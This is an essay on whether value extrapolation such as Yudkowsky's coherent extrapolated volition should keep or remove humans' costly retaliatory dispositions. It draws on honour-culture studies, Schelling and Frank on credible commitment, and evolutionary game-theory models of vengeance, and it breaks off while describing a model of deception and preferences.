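# Should value extrapolation keep or discard humans' strategically useful irrational commitments?

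## The question and the ideas it needs

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and had better character. People want many things out of ignorance, haste or bad temper that they would, on reflection, be glad to stop wanting, but some people's bad temper also protects them.

A herder lives a long way from any court or police post. He answers every insult and theft with violence, even though the fighting harms him far more than losing a sheep would. His neighbours know this, so few of them insult him and even fewer steal from his flock. Suppose we used a procedure to work out what he would want if he were calmer and better informed, found that he would rather not be vengeful, and removed his vengefulness. He would be a nicer man, but he might become poorer once his neighbours noticed the change.

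The herder is invented, but his circumstances are real. In a review of research on "cultures of honour", Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2019) describe places where thieves can easily carry off a person's livelihood and the law is too weak to stop them. A man there needs a reputation for hitting back hard at any threat, real or imagined, because it deters others. It may also make them polite. According to the Leiden Psychology Blog's *About polite Moroccans and rude Dutch*, people take care not to give offence where doing so is dangerous.

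The evidence for that last step is limited. Harinck, Shafa and colleagues (2013), in *The good news about honor culture*, put 41 people from honour cultures and 41 from other backgrounds into a conflict, with or without an insult. Those from honour cultures handled the conflict more constructively than the others when nobody insulted them. This result is about their own behaviour, so it doesn't establish that known avengers receive fewer insults. The politeness can also backfire. Cohen, Vandello and colleagues (1999), in *When You Call Me That, Smile!*, found that Americans from the South were slower than northerners to notice signs of hostility in dangerous situations, and they suggest that norms of politeness and norms of violence reinforce each other.

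A readiness to take revenge that protects each herder may also leave a whole region of herders worse off. In *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2021) found that the descendants of herders around the world put more weight on revenge, have more armed conflicts and are more likely to fight in retaliation.

### What extrapolation changes

The best-known proposal for value extrapolation comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not help him, because in an ordinary sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

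Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extrapolates everyone's values together. In Yudkowsky's formulation, an extremely powerful AI would act on the wishes people would have in common if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together.

Fred's mistake about the boxes is easy to correct, and nobody would miss it, but revenge is a harder case. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family from *Romeo and Juliet*. A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time could change that person's mind. The example covers the harm that revenge does, but not how the Capulets will act once they learn that nobody will take revenge on them.

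Two bodies of work bear on that omission. Economists and psychologists have studied how anger and vengefulness change other people's behaviour, while writers on extrapolation have studied which desires survive reflection. The two have developed mostly separately, so the claim that extrapolation could remove the protection anger and vengefulness give people is an inference from both, and no one in either field has tested it.

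### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The account of how irrational commitments protect people rests on a puzzle about threats. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling distinguishes threats to do what one would have an incentive to do from threats to act against one's incentives. A firm that promises to match a rival's price cut is usually announcing what it would do anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that will not give way, or a union that threatens a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour, has no reason to carry out the threat, either before it fails or after.

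Both still have a reason to bind themselves, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling observes that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is that anyone will have to inflict it. The commitment problem is how to convince others that you will do something you would rather not do when the time comes. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others believe because you will carry it out even if doing so leaves you worse off.

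*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) reports experiments with a game that illustrates this. Two players can receive up to 20 dollars in total. The first mover can share, which ends the game with 7 dollars for her and 13 for the second mover, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second mover can accept, which leaves her with 17 dollars and him with 3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

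The standard prediction comes from working backwards from the last move. If the second mover cares only about money, he accepts, because 3 dollars is more than none. The first mover foresees this and grabs, because 17 dollars is more than 7. He can swear beforehand that he will punish her, but she has no reason to believe him, and game theorists call such a threat non-credible. If she were certain that he would punish, she would share, and he would collect 13 dollars instead of 3. His willingness to hurt himself would earn him 10 dollars, and he would never lose the 3 dollars that punishing her would cost.

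Schelling lists several ways to commit to a threat. A person can sign a contract with a third party, stake a reputation, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. A person can also pretend to want revenge so badly that the damage to himself no longer matters, though Schelling adds that this option is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a house seller who responds to a low offer by shouting, storming out and slamming the door, and who may get a better price than a calm seller would. They credit the economist Robert Frank with the theory that natural selection shaped passions such as rage to serve as internal commitment devices.

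### Anger, vengeance and honour

People use these words interchangeably in everyday speech, but the differences in their meaning matter for extrapolation. A man who hears his father mocked at a wedding may be furious that evening. He may still be planning revenge a year later, long after the fury has gone. Or he may not want to do anything, and act only because the village is waiting to see whether he will.

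Anger is the episode, and in the model that Dufwenberg and colleagues use, it grows out of frustration, which is the gap between the payoff a person expected and the best payoff still within reach. A second mover who expected the first mover to share expected 13 dollars. When she grabs, the best he can get is 3, so his frustration is 10. The greater his frustration, the more he will give up to hurt her. A second mover who expected her to grab feels no frustration and takes the 3 dollars. The same act can therefore provoke anger or not, depending on what the victim expected.

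Vengeance is the desire to make a wrongdoer suffer because of the wrong. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) collects earlier definitions. The social theorist Jon Elster defined revenge as accepting some loss or risk in order to inflict suffering on those who inflicted it first. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke held that revenge is personal and serves no further purpose. McCullough and his co-authors prefer to define it by its function, as harm produced by a mental system that evolved because it deterred others from doing harm. An avenger may fit both Uniacke's definition and theirs, since a person can want the suffering for its own sake while having that desire because it protected his ancestors. They cite estimates that a desire for revenge plays a causal part in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide.

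Honour is a reputation together with a code that requires certain responses. The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, whom Uskul and colleagues quote, defined it as a person's value both in his own eyes and in those of his society. In an honour culture, people can easily lose this value, for instance by leaving an insult unanswered, and they recover it with difficulty. In what researchers call dignity cultures, people regard a person's worth as inborn and impossible to lose, and they leave the punishment of wrongs to the state. An honour code can lead a man to retaliate even when he is neither angry nor vengeful. It also requires him to return gifts and hospitality, sometimes at great expense, so a procedure that removed the code would remove these obligations as well as the violence.

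Each of the three can produce a disposition to retaliate, a standing tendency to punish a wrong at a net cost to oneself.

### In what sense they are irrational

Philosophers since the Stoics have called revenge irrational, in various senses. Here, an act of retaliation is irrational if its harms outweigh its benefits from the moment of acting onwards. This standard applies causal decision theory (CDT), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, where only what the option would cause counts in its favour. To apply CDT, as Yudkowsky explains in *Causal decision theories*, one pictures the world as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the act, and works out what follows.

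When the second mover in the game chooses, the grab has already happened, and nothing he does can change that. Punishing would cost him 3 dollars and recover nothing, so under CDT he should accept.

This verdict does not apply when retaliation brings enough later benefit to make up for the loss. A shopkeeper who spends more on prosecuting a petty thief than the thief took may still come out ahead if the next ten thieves hear about it. Schelling describes the same reasoning between parties who will meet again, where standing firm now is worth the loss because it makes later threats believable. Retaliation of this sort can be rational under CDT because it causes the later benefits. It is irrational when the loss exceeds the gain in reputation, as when an avenger ruins himself over a slight, or when no one will ever hear of the act.

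The verdict also applies to the act, and a disposition can be worth having even when some of the acts it leads to are not worth doing. Suppose the second mover plays the game many times, each time against a new opponent who will grab unless she expects punishment. If he always accepts, he makes 3 dollars a game. If he always punishes, he makes 13 dollars when his opponent believes he will and nothing when she does not. Each punishment loses him the 3 dollars he would have made by accepting, but punishing is still the better habit as long as more than 3 opponents in 13 believe he will do it.

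In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes a similar tension for commitments in general. Committing to an option seems redundant if one already prefers it and irrational if one does not. Yet in some situations, only people who can commit to the option they like less get the benefits of cooperation or self-control.

### The ultimatum game

Researchers often study this conflict in the laboratory with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, such as 10 dollars. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share, but if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players cannot haggle, and in the one-shot version they never play each other again.

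Standard game theory treats the ultimatum game like the grabbing game. A responder who cares only about money prefers 1 dollar to none and so accepts any positive offer. Knowing this, the proposer offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. A responder who follows CDT also accepts, because rejecting an offer that has already been made cannot make it larger. With no later rounds, there is no reputation to protect, so a responder who rejects a low offer is irrational in the narrow sense above. People still reject low offers, and Reed and DeScioli describe it as a common finding that responders frequently reject offers below half.

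A proposer who expects a low offer to be rejected has a reason to offer more than 1 dollar. The ultimatum game is thus a simple version of the herder's situation, with rejection in place of the blood feud. But the sums are small, the players are usually strangers, and a rejection starts no cycle of reprisals.

### Keep, discard or replace

If extrapolation comes upon a disposition to retaliate, there are three things it could do.

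Extrapolation could keep the disposition as a value. On this view, the herder cares about being ready to answer an insult, and a better-informed herder would still want to be that kind of man, perhaps more so once he understood how the trait protects him. But that protection alone gives him a reason to want the trait only as a tool. To count as a value, the trait would have to matter to him even if nobody were tempted to rob him.

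Extrapolation could discard the disposition, as happens in the long talk about the Capulets. The argument for discarding it is that it leads to killings, feuds that outlive their causes, and regret once people cool down. This argument is strongest where something else, such as a working police force, already keeps thieves away. Where nothing else does, discarding the disposition gives an advantage to anyone who has kept theirs.

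Extrapolation could also replace the disposition with a deliberate policy that serves the same purpose. The herder would give up his anger but still punish theft, because he had judged that a person with that policy does better than a person without it. Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can resolutely stick to a plan even when it conflicts with present preferences. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in, such conduct would be rational from the start. If that works, extrapolation could remove the hatred without reducing safety. But the policy deters theft only if the neighbours believe the herder will follow it. They could see his rage, but now they must take the word of a calm man who would clearly prefer to stay at home once the sheep are gone.

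## How anger, vengeance and honour make threats believable

The herder's neighbours believed in his rage because they could see it and doubted that he could stop it. Economists took roughly thirty years to turn that observation into a theory, starting from an example of Schelling's about a kidnapping. *Passions Within Reason* (Frank, 1988) retells it. A kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to release his victim, but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but both of them know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word, so he reluctantly decides that he must kill her. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something to blackmail her with, either by confessing to a crime or by letting him photograph her doing something disgraceful. She then has a reason to stay silent after her release, so he can let her go.

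An emotion can hold a person to a commitment, as the photographs do. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, applied this idea to both promises and threats. Someone who would feel wretched about cheating has a private reason to keep a promise, and someone who would be enraged by an injury has one to carry out a threat. Frank at first thought the idea was his own, but then learned that Schelling had sketched it in a short 1978 paper, the economist George Akerlof had published a fuller version in 1983, and Hirshleifer had taken it further in a 1984 draft. He says none of them had addressed how other people find out what a person is disposed to feel.

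### The stolen briefcase

Frank's main example is a theft. Jones owns a 200-dollar briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges. He would get the briefcase back and Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but Jones would lose 300 dollars in earnings by spending the day in court. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so a tough reputation among local thieves would not help him. Prosecuting would therefore leave him 100 dollars worse off than doing nothing. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely.

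Now suppose that Jones has a temper. The theft makes him angry, and his anger makes punishing Smith worth *a* dollars to him. He prosecutes if 200 + *a* is greater than 300, so the punishment must be worth more than 100 dollars to him. If it is worth 150, he leaves court 50 dollars ahead by his own reckoning, though 100 dollars poorer in money and goods. Smith foresees this and leaves the briefcase alone, so Jones keeps it without spending a day in court.

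Frank compares an emotion of this kind to a tax. A wronged man can let the wrong pass, but he goes on resenting it, just as a hungry man who refuses food stays hungry. Anger therefore makes restraint harder, but not impossible. If the case took four days instead of one, Jones would lose 1,200 dollars in earnings, and 150 dollars' worth of anger would no longer be enough to make him go to court, so a thief who knew this could take the briefcase without expecting to be prosecuted.

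Smith doesn't have to be certain that Jones has a temper to be deterred. Suppose Smith values the briefcase at 200 dollars and would pay 6,000 to avoid 60 days in jail. If *p* is the chance that Jones prosecutes, the theft is worth 200(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p* to Smith, which is negative once *p* passes about 3 per cent. A slight suspicion is enough when the punishment is so much larger than the prize. Frank makes a similar point with weather forecasts. Knowing that there is a 20 per cent chance of rain helps if you are planning a day outdoors, and a rough guess about someone's character can be useful too.

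Jones might also warn Smith in advance. Dufwenberg and colleagues propose that spoken threats work together with beliefs and emotions. They describe anger as frustrated expectation, which suggests that if Jones expects his warning to work and Smith ignores it, Jones will be angrier and readier to punish him than if he had given no warning.

### What the anger has to be like

The briefcase is safe only if Jones can't control his anger. If he could calm down after working out what a day in court would cost, Smith would expect him to do so. Anger that a person keeps up because it is useful therefore deters theft less effectively than anger he can't help. The New York Review of Books found this part of Frank's argument seemingly paradoxical, since it implies that impulsive people do better for themselves than people who calculate.

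Reed and DeScioli suggest that an emotion might resist calculation because emotions are evolved procedures that weigh costs and benefits in their own way and often ignore what a person consciously believes. People feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know it is sterile. Similarly, Jones could be furious about a theft in a town he is leaving for good.

Frank was writing sixteen years before Yudkowsky's proposal, so he had no reason to apply this to value extrapolation. Many people wish they had more control over their tempers. A procedure that gave them that control could destroy their anger's value as a threat even if it left the anger itself in place, because others would expect them to restrain it.

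Others must also be able to see the disposition. Frank describes a political rally at Berkeley where a young man who had taken some drug sat on the steps with no expression. An Irish setter came out of the crowd, walked round him and urinated on his back. The young man didn't move. Nobody watching was much surprised that the dog had picked out the one person there who would do nothing about it. Retaliating would have gained him nothing once his shirt was wet, as Frank points out, but looking like someone who might retaliate would have protected him. Observability is the chance that others recognise a person's disposition before they decide how to treat that person. In Frank's account, it depends on such things as posture, breathing, tone of voice and the muscles of the face.

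Reed and DeScioli tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. People played the ultimatum game online for one dollar. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video of the responder, played by an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 per cent of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, presumably because people already believe that a responder will reject less than half. This fits the theory's prediction that anger helps only when the threat would otherwise be in doubt.

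But the actress was following a script and had no grievance against the people watching her. If a performance can raise offers, people without tempers have a reason to fake anger. Frank accepts that looking vengeful without being so would be better still, but he compares the problem to mimicry in butterflies. Monarchs taste foul, and predators have learned to avoid their wing markings. Viceroys have similar markings without the taste. If every tasty butterfly could copy the markings immediately and without using any resources, the copies would outnumber the originals and predators would stop paying attention to markings. Predators still pay attention, so Frank infers that copying must take time or resources. He thinks the same holds for emotions, and that people who fake anger are easier to catch than people who fake joy.

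Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, admires the book but doubts this step. Many psychopaths seem trustworthy, so faking can't be very difficult. Perhaps fakers fail to multiply because people eventually find them out, in which case, Collins argues, reputation explains much of what Frank attributes to faces. The objection has some force against the briefcase example, where Smith and Jones may never have met, but much less in a village, where everyone remembers how everyone else behaved last time.

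The anger must also respond to wrongs. A man who attacks people whenever he loses money, whether through theft, hail or fair competition, gives nobody a reason to treat him well, because he may attack them anyway. A threat has to include an unspoken promise to leave people alone if they behave. Hatred that doesn't depend on what the other person did fails for the same reason.

An emotion can meet all of these conditions and still not keep the peace. Frank opens his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia whose feud lasted more than 35 years. Each attack avenged the one before. On New Year's night of 1888, the Hatfields tried to end the feud by burning the McCoys' farmhouse and shooting them as they ran out. They killed two of the children, but the father escaped, and he and his relatives spent the following years killing Hatfields.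 Either family could have stopped the violence at any time by not avenging the latest attack.

Both sides in that feud must have known the other would retaliate, yet the attacks went on. This is probably because Smith weighs a briefcase against two months in jail, while a man avenging his daughter makes no such calculation. Jones's anger therefore protects him well against a calculating thief but does little to protect him from someone as angry as he is.

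### Honour as a public record

A stranger has little but a man's face to show whether he would retaliate, and faces are hard to read. An honour culture makes his willingness to retaliate public. His neighbours can predict how he will respond to a theft from how he responded to the last insult, without having to judge whether he was really angry. This also explains why men in such cultures fight over trifles. An insult may do no harm in itself, but neighbours will use his response to judge how he would react to something more serious.

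The best-known experiments on this come from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on the American South. For *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues recruited white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a corridor and called them an "asshole". Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners, against 42 per cent in southerners who were not insulted. The insult made little difference to northerners, whose cortisol rose by 33 per cent with it and 39 per cent without it.

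In another of these experiments, a second accomplice, a very large man, then walked straight towards the student down a passage too narrow for both. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, sooner than northerners. Southerners who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult hardly changed when northerners stepped aside.

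These students had no herds to protect, and the large man had done nothing to them. The results support the psychological part of the mechanism, since an insult made some men readier for a confrontation, but they don't show that other people leave such men alone.

Honour and anger also work in different situations. Honour works even on a calm man, but it may have little effect on Jones, who is leaving town and won't hear what the neighbours think, unless he has come to share the code and would despise himself for breaking it. Anger can work on him even if nobody will judge him afterwards.

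If a procedure changed what people want, others would notice the loss of anger sooner than the loss of concern for honour. A man who lost the capacity for anger overnight would show it in his face the next morning, but if he stopped caring about honour, his reputation would still protect him until the first time he let an insult pass.

### Anger as bargaining

Frank's theory concentrates on one use of anger. Smith-Lovin (*Can Emotionality and Rationality be Reconciled?*, 1993) complained that economists bring in emotions only to solve commitment problems, while sociologists find them throughout social life. Evolutionary psychologists have since developed a rival account in which people use anger to bargain for better treatment. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (*The grammar of anger*, 2017) call it the recalibrational theory, because it holds that anger works by resetting how much weight another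 person gives to the angry person's welfare.

They measure that weight with a welfare tradeoff ratio. X's ratio towards Y is the benefit to X divided by the cost to Y at the point where X becomes willing to impose the cost. If the ratio is 1/2, X will impose a cost of 2 on Y to gain 1, but won't impose a cost of 9 to gain 4, since 4/9 is less than 1/2. People have an idea of the ratio others owe them, and they become angry when someone's behaviour reveals a lower one. They can then raise that person's ratio by threatening harm or, where the two cooperate, by threatening to stop helping.

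The recalibrational theory predicts that Jones will be angrier if Smith steals his briefcase as a joke than if Smith badly needs it, even though Jones loses the same 200 dollars either way. If Smith needs the briefcase and gets 190 dollars' worth of use from it, the theft shows that he gives a dollar of Jones's at most 95 per cent of the weight he gives his own, so he may still respect Jones a good deal. If he takes it as a joke and gets 10 dollars' worth of fun, the figure is at most 5 per cent. If anger served only to deter thieves, Jones should if anything be angrier at the Smith who gains 190 dollars, because he is harder to deter.

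Sell and colleagues ran 23 experiments using short stories about conflicts, with participants from the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and the Shuar, a people of hunters and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In all six places, people judged that anger would be stronger when the harm was large, when the offender gained little by it, and when the offender knew whom he was harming. Offenders tended to argue about the same points, saying that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known who the victim was.

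The evidence on the effect of the offender's gain favours bargaining over pure deterrence. But it is limited, because participants judged how angry someone would be rather than getting angry themselves. Sell and colleagues also report that their results contradict equity theory and social constructivism, not Frank's theory.

The two accounts also differ on apologies. Sell and colleagues cite evidence that a sincere apology is the best way to end someone's anger, even without compensation. This makes sense if anger serves to change the offender's attitude, since a sincere apology is a sign that it has changed. It is harder to explain if anger serves to make threats believable, because if an apology were enough to calm Jones, Smith could take the briefcase, say sorry and keep it.

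The two accounts differ most over whether anger needs a future encounter to be useful. On the bargaining account, anger helps Jones by getting him better treatment later, so it is wasted on a thief he will never meet again. Frank sends Jones to a distant city to rule out that later benefit. On Frank's account, the benefit comes earlier, when Smith decides not to steal.

Both accounts could be true of the same emotion, but they have different implications for extrapolation. If anger mainly serves to renegotiate ongoing relationships, a calm person could get much of the benefit by complaining or withdrawing help, which would often be rational under causal decision theory. If it mainly serves to deter people one meets only once, calm complaint is a poor substitute. These implications are inferred from the two theories, since neither side wrote with extrapolation in mind.

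### Revenge and forgiveness

McCullough and colleagues use the same ratio to explain revenge, and they distinguish two forms of it. One is the regard people have for you because of what you or your allies might do if you found out how they had treated you. The other is the regard they would have anyway, because their own welfare depends on yours. A worker who is careful around a feared colleague in the office but runs him down in private has mostly the first kind of regard for him. Revenge raises this first kind by making others more careful around the avenger, but it doesn't make them any fonder of him, so it gives little protection against a thief who is sure nobody will catch him.

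Taking revenge can also mean losing a useful relationship. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second evolved system, for forgiveness, which holds revenge back and produces signs of goodwill towards the offender. The outcome depends on how likely the victim thinks the offender is to do it again and how valuable the victim expects the relationship to be. They predict that people will forgive an injury from a valuable friend who is unlikely to repeat it, but avenge the same injury from a dangerous person with nothing to offer.

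In Frank's terms, such discretion weakens the threat. A friend who knows he is worth keeping can work out that he may get away with more. The threat is therefore most credible towards strangers and enemies and least credible towards the people with the most chances to take advantage. This may be an acceptable drawback, since friends usually have other reasons to behave well.

The paired systems also bear on whether losing the desire for revenge would be an improvement. Therapists have long treated the desire as something like a disease, with forgiveness as the cure. McCullough and colleagues grant that therapies promoting forgiveness generally reduce anxiety and depression and raise self-esteem, but they point out that suppressing a cough can also make a patient feel better, though coughing is part of the body's defences. So the desire for revenge could be useful to people even if they are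 happier without it.

### Is the game theory sound?

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) criticise the theory behind Frank's account. They read Frank as claiming that emotions make people carry out their threats and promises reliably enough to sustain cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They argue that Frank must be relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximisation, the idea that a rational player can hold back from the most profitable act. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics allows this.

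The difficulty arises because game theorists normally let a game's payoffs include everything a player cares about. If guilt makes a player prefer cooperating to cheating, cheating no longer gives him the higher payoff, and he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma any more. Collins, in the teaching notes *Emotions*, accordingly describes emotions as changing a game's payoffs and therefore its outcome.

Ross and Dumouchel still think Frank found something real. In their alternative, emotions are social signals rather than inner states, and their meaning depends on a culture's conventions. The signals help people settle which game they are playing. When the house seller storms out, for instance, the buyer might conclude that they are no longer haggling and that the issue is now respect. Such emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does,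 but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

Frank answered in the same issue of the journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, and Ross and Dumouchel replied with *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). As the titles suggest, the argument had moved to whether people can tell that someone's feelings are genuine, the point that troubled Collins.

The mathematical objection hardly affects the briefcase example, which isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Once Jones's anger is worth 150 dollars to him, ordinary backward reasoning from the last move shows that he will prosecute, and that Smith will therefore not steal. Frank treats emotions and tastes as interchangeable in his analysis. He also notes that many writers call an act rational if it is an effective means to the person's goal, whatever the goal is, and that even the bloodiest feud can then count as rational. He prefers to use "rational" to mean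 self-interested, but says that nothing important depends on this choice of definition.

For value extrapolation, it matters whether Jones, in his anger, has miscalculated. If he has, better information and clearer thinking should correct him. But he may have calculated correctly, knowing what a day in court costs and being willing to pay it to see Smith punished.

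## When a disposition to retaliate pays

If Jones knows what a day in court will cost and goes anyway, he gets what he wants by acting on his temper. He may still end up poorer than a calm man. Whether he does depends on how often thieves recognise his temper before they steal, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how often they would have to for him to end up richer.

Suppose an attack costs a calm person *L*. The same attack costs a vengeful person *L* + *c*, where *c* is the net cost of retaliating, since he bears the loss and then pays to punish it. Suppose also that attackers spare only the people they recognise as vengeful, and that they recognise a vengeful person with probability *q*. The calm person loses *L* every time. The vengeful person loses nothing with probability *q* and *L* + *c* the rest of the time, which comes to (1 − *q*)(*L* + *c*) on average. This is less than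 *L* when

*q* > *c*/(*L* + *c*).

For Jones, *L* is 200 dollars, the value of the briefcase, and *c* is 100 dollars, the 300 he loses in earnings minus the 200 he gets back in court. The threshold is therefore 100/300, or one third. If thieves recognise his temper half the time, he loses 150 dollars on average, compared with 200 for the calm man. If they recognise it only a quarter of the time, he loses 225. The same formula applies to the second mover in the grabbing game. A grab cost him 10 dollars and punishing it cost another 3, so he needed more than 3 in 13 opponents to believe him.

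The threshold falls as retaliation gets cheaper. If punishing Smith cost Jones a net 20 dollars, only one thief in eleven would need to recognise him. If it cost 1,000 dollars, five in six would need to.

A calm person can also pretend to be vengeful. If he succeeds with probability *f*, his average loss falls to (1 − *f*)*L* and the threshold becomes (*c* + *fL*)/(*L* + *c*). When *f* is 20 per cent, the threshold rises from one third to about 0.47. Jones's temper costs him no more than before, but he now has to do better than a calm man who loses 160 dollars on average instead of 200.

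All this assumes that thieves rob everyone they don't recognise as vengeful, and a cautious thief might not. Smith won't steal if the chance of prosecution is above about 3 per cent. If he can't tell owners apart but knows that 5 per cent of them would prosecute, he leaves every briefcase alone. Calm owners are then as safe as vengeful ones and never have to go to court.

### Why a costly preference can spread

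Economists who study how such dispositions survive mostly use the indirect evolutionary approach. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) traces it to work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. In these models, preferences guide behaviour, but material payoffs decide which preferences become more common, whether people inherit them or pick them up by imitation. Jones prosecutes because punishing Smith is worth 150 dollars to him, but only the briefcase and the lost earnings affect whether his preference spreads. A taste for revenge can therefore last only if the people who have it do at least as well materially as the people who don't.

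In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) prove which outcomes of this process can be stable when people meet at random and play a two-person game. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that people couldn't all earn more by changing their behaviour together. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which neither player could earn more by changing only his own action. In that case, every strict equilibrium, where either player would earn less by changing only his own action, is stable.

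The result about visible preferences is easiest to explain with a population where everyone cheats everyone else. If a few newcomers cheat the old inhabitants but cooperate with each other, they do as well as the inhabitants in most encounters and better in the rest, so their numbers grow. They can only cooperate selectively like this if they can recognise each other.

When others can't see a person's preferences, those preferences can't affect how they treat him. Thieves rob vengeful and calm people equally often, and the vengeful lose *c* more each time, so vengefulness dies out. Wang and Wu note that both of Dekel and colleagues' conclusions still hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost perfectly hidden.

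Some commitments other than anger also need to be visible to work. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, study people who commit themselves by ignoring differences between outcomes. For example, a car buyer hoping for an offer near $16,000 might treat $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000. This can work if sellers are likely enough to notice the buyer's attitude. If they almost never notice, it can produce only the Nash equilibria that were possible without it.

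### Vengeful and calm people together

Most real dispositions are partly visible. Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, ask whether vengefulness can survive in a large population where people sometimes misjudge one another and make mistakes. In their game, one player decides whether to trust another, like a lender deciding whether to lend to a borrower. If the lender keeps her money, both get 0. If she lends and the borrower repays, both get 1. If he defaults, he gets 2 and she loses 1.

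A calm lender can do nothing useful about a default, so the borrower would default, and she doesn't lend. A vengeful lender would punish him for defaulting. In Friedman and Singh's numerical example, she loses half a unit for each unit of harm she does to him. She does 4 units of harm, which leaves him with −2 instead of 2 and her with −3 instead of −1. If he is sure she is vengeful, he repays.

Friedman and Singh then assume that borrowers misjudge a lender's temperament 10 per cent of the time, and that both players do the opposite of what they intended 5 per cent of the time. A borrower who means to repay might oversleep or get stuck in traffic. What happens depends on how many lenders are vengeful:

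| Share of lenders who are vengeful | What people try to do | Average payoff to a calm lender | Average payoff to a vengeful lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Nobody lends, and borrowers would default | −0.045 | −0.140 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only vengeful lenders lend, and borrowers repay those who look vengeful | −0.036 | 0.418 |
| Above 75% | Everyone lends, and borrowers repay everyone | 0.855 | 0.760 |

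The first two ranges overlap, and either pattern can occur in the overlap. Vengeful lenders do much better than calm ones when they are uncommon but borrowers take them seriously, so their share grows. Once they make up more than three quarters of all lenders, borrowers repay everybody and calm lenders do better by 0.095, which is exactly what vengeful lenders spend on punishing borrowers who defaulted by accident.

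In the first pattern, calm lenders lose less than vengeful ones, so the vengeful die out and lending stops. In the other two, the type that earns more spreads until the pattern breaks down. Friedman and Singh therefore look for states in which every surviving type earns the same and no newcomer could earn more. They also let the strength of vengefulness evolve, assuming that very vengeful people are easier to recognise than mildly vengeful ones.

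They find two such states. In one, everyone is calm and nobody lends except by mistake. In the other, vengeful and calm lenders coexist, and both lend and benefit from it. This second state exists as long as mistakes make up less than about 23 per cent of actions when people are fairly good at judging temperament, or less than about 13 per cent when they are worse at it. As people get better at judging temperament, the vengefulness that survives becomes milder, because lenders don't need to be as fierce for borrowers to notice.

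The equal payoffs also matter for value extrapolation, although Friedman and Singh were writing about evolution and not about deliberately changing people. A single lender who lost her vengefulness, and whom borrowers then treated like any other calm lender, would on average be no poorer. But if every lender lost it, borrowers would have no reason to repay anyone, and lending would stop. A procedure that assessed each lender separately could therefore find that vengefulness made none of them better off, yet ruin them all by removing it.

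The good state is also hard to reach. In a population where everyone is calm, the first vengeful lenders are harmed by taking revenge and get no benefit from it, because borrowers don't expect to meet them. Friedman and Singh suggest that mild vengefulness could start in small groups, where it becomes useful sooner, and spread to larger ones later. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2003), their earlier work on this problem, also considers how a group's norms can support vengefulness when members deal with outsiders.

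The result also depends on how quickly misjudgements become rarer as vengefulness grows. If people still misjudge even the very vengeful fairly often, the good state can disappear. Friedman and Singh leave open what would happen if calm lenders learned to look vengeful.

### Who can afford to pretend

A calm man who passes for vengeful is protected without having to take revenge. If pretending gives him a 20 per cent chance of keeping his 200-dollar briefcase, it is worth up to 40 dollars each time he meets a thief. Frank's answer, which he illustrated with butterflies, was that copying must take time or resources. But he assumed this, whereas a full account would let the ability to deceive evolve too.

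*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) builds such a model. Each person has a set of preferences and a level of cunning, and a higher level means a larger deduction from their payoff. When two people with different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both are equally cunning, they see each other's preferences and play accordingly.

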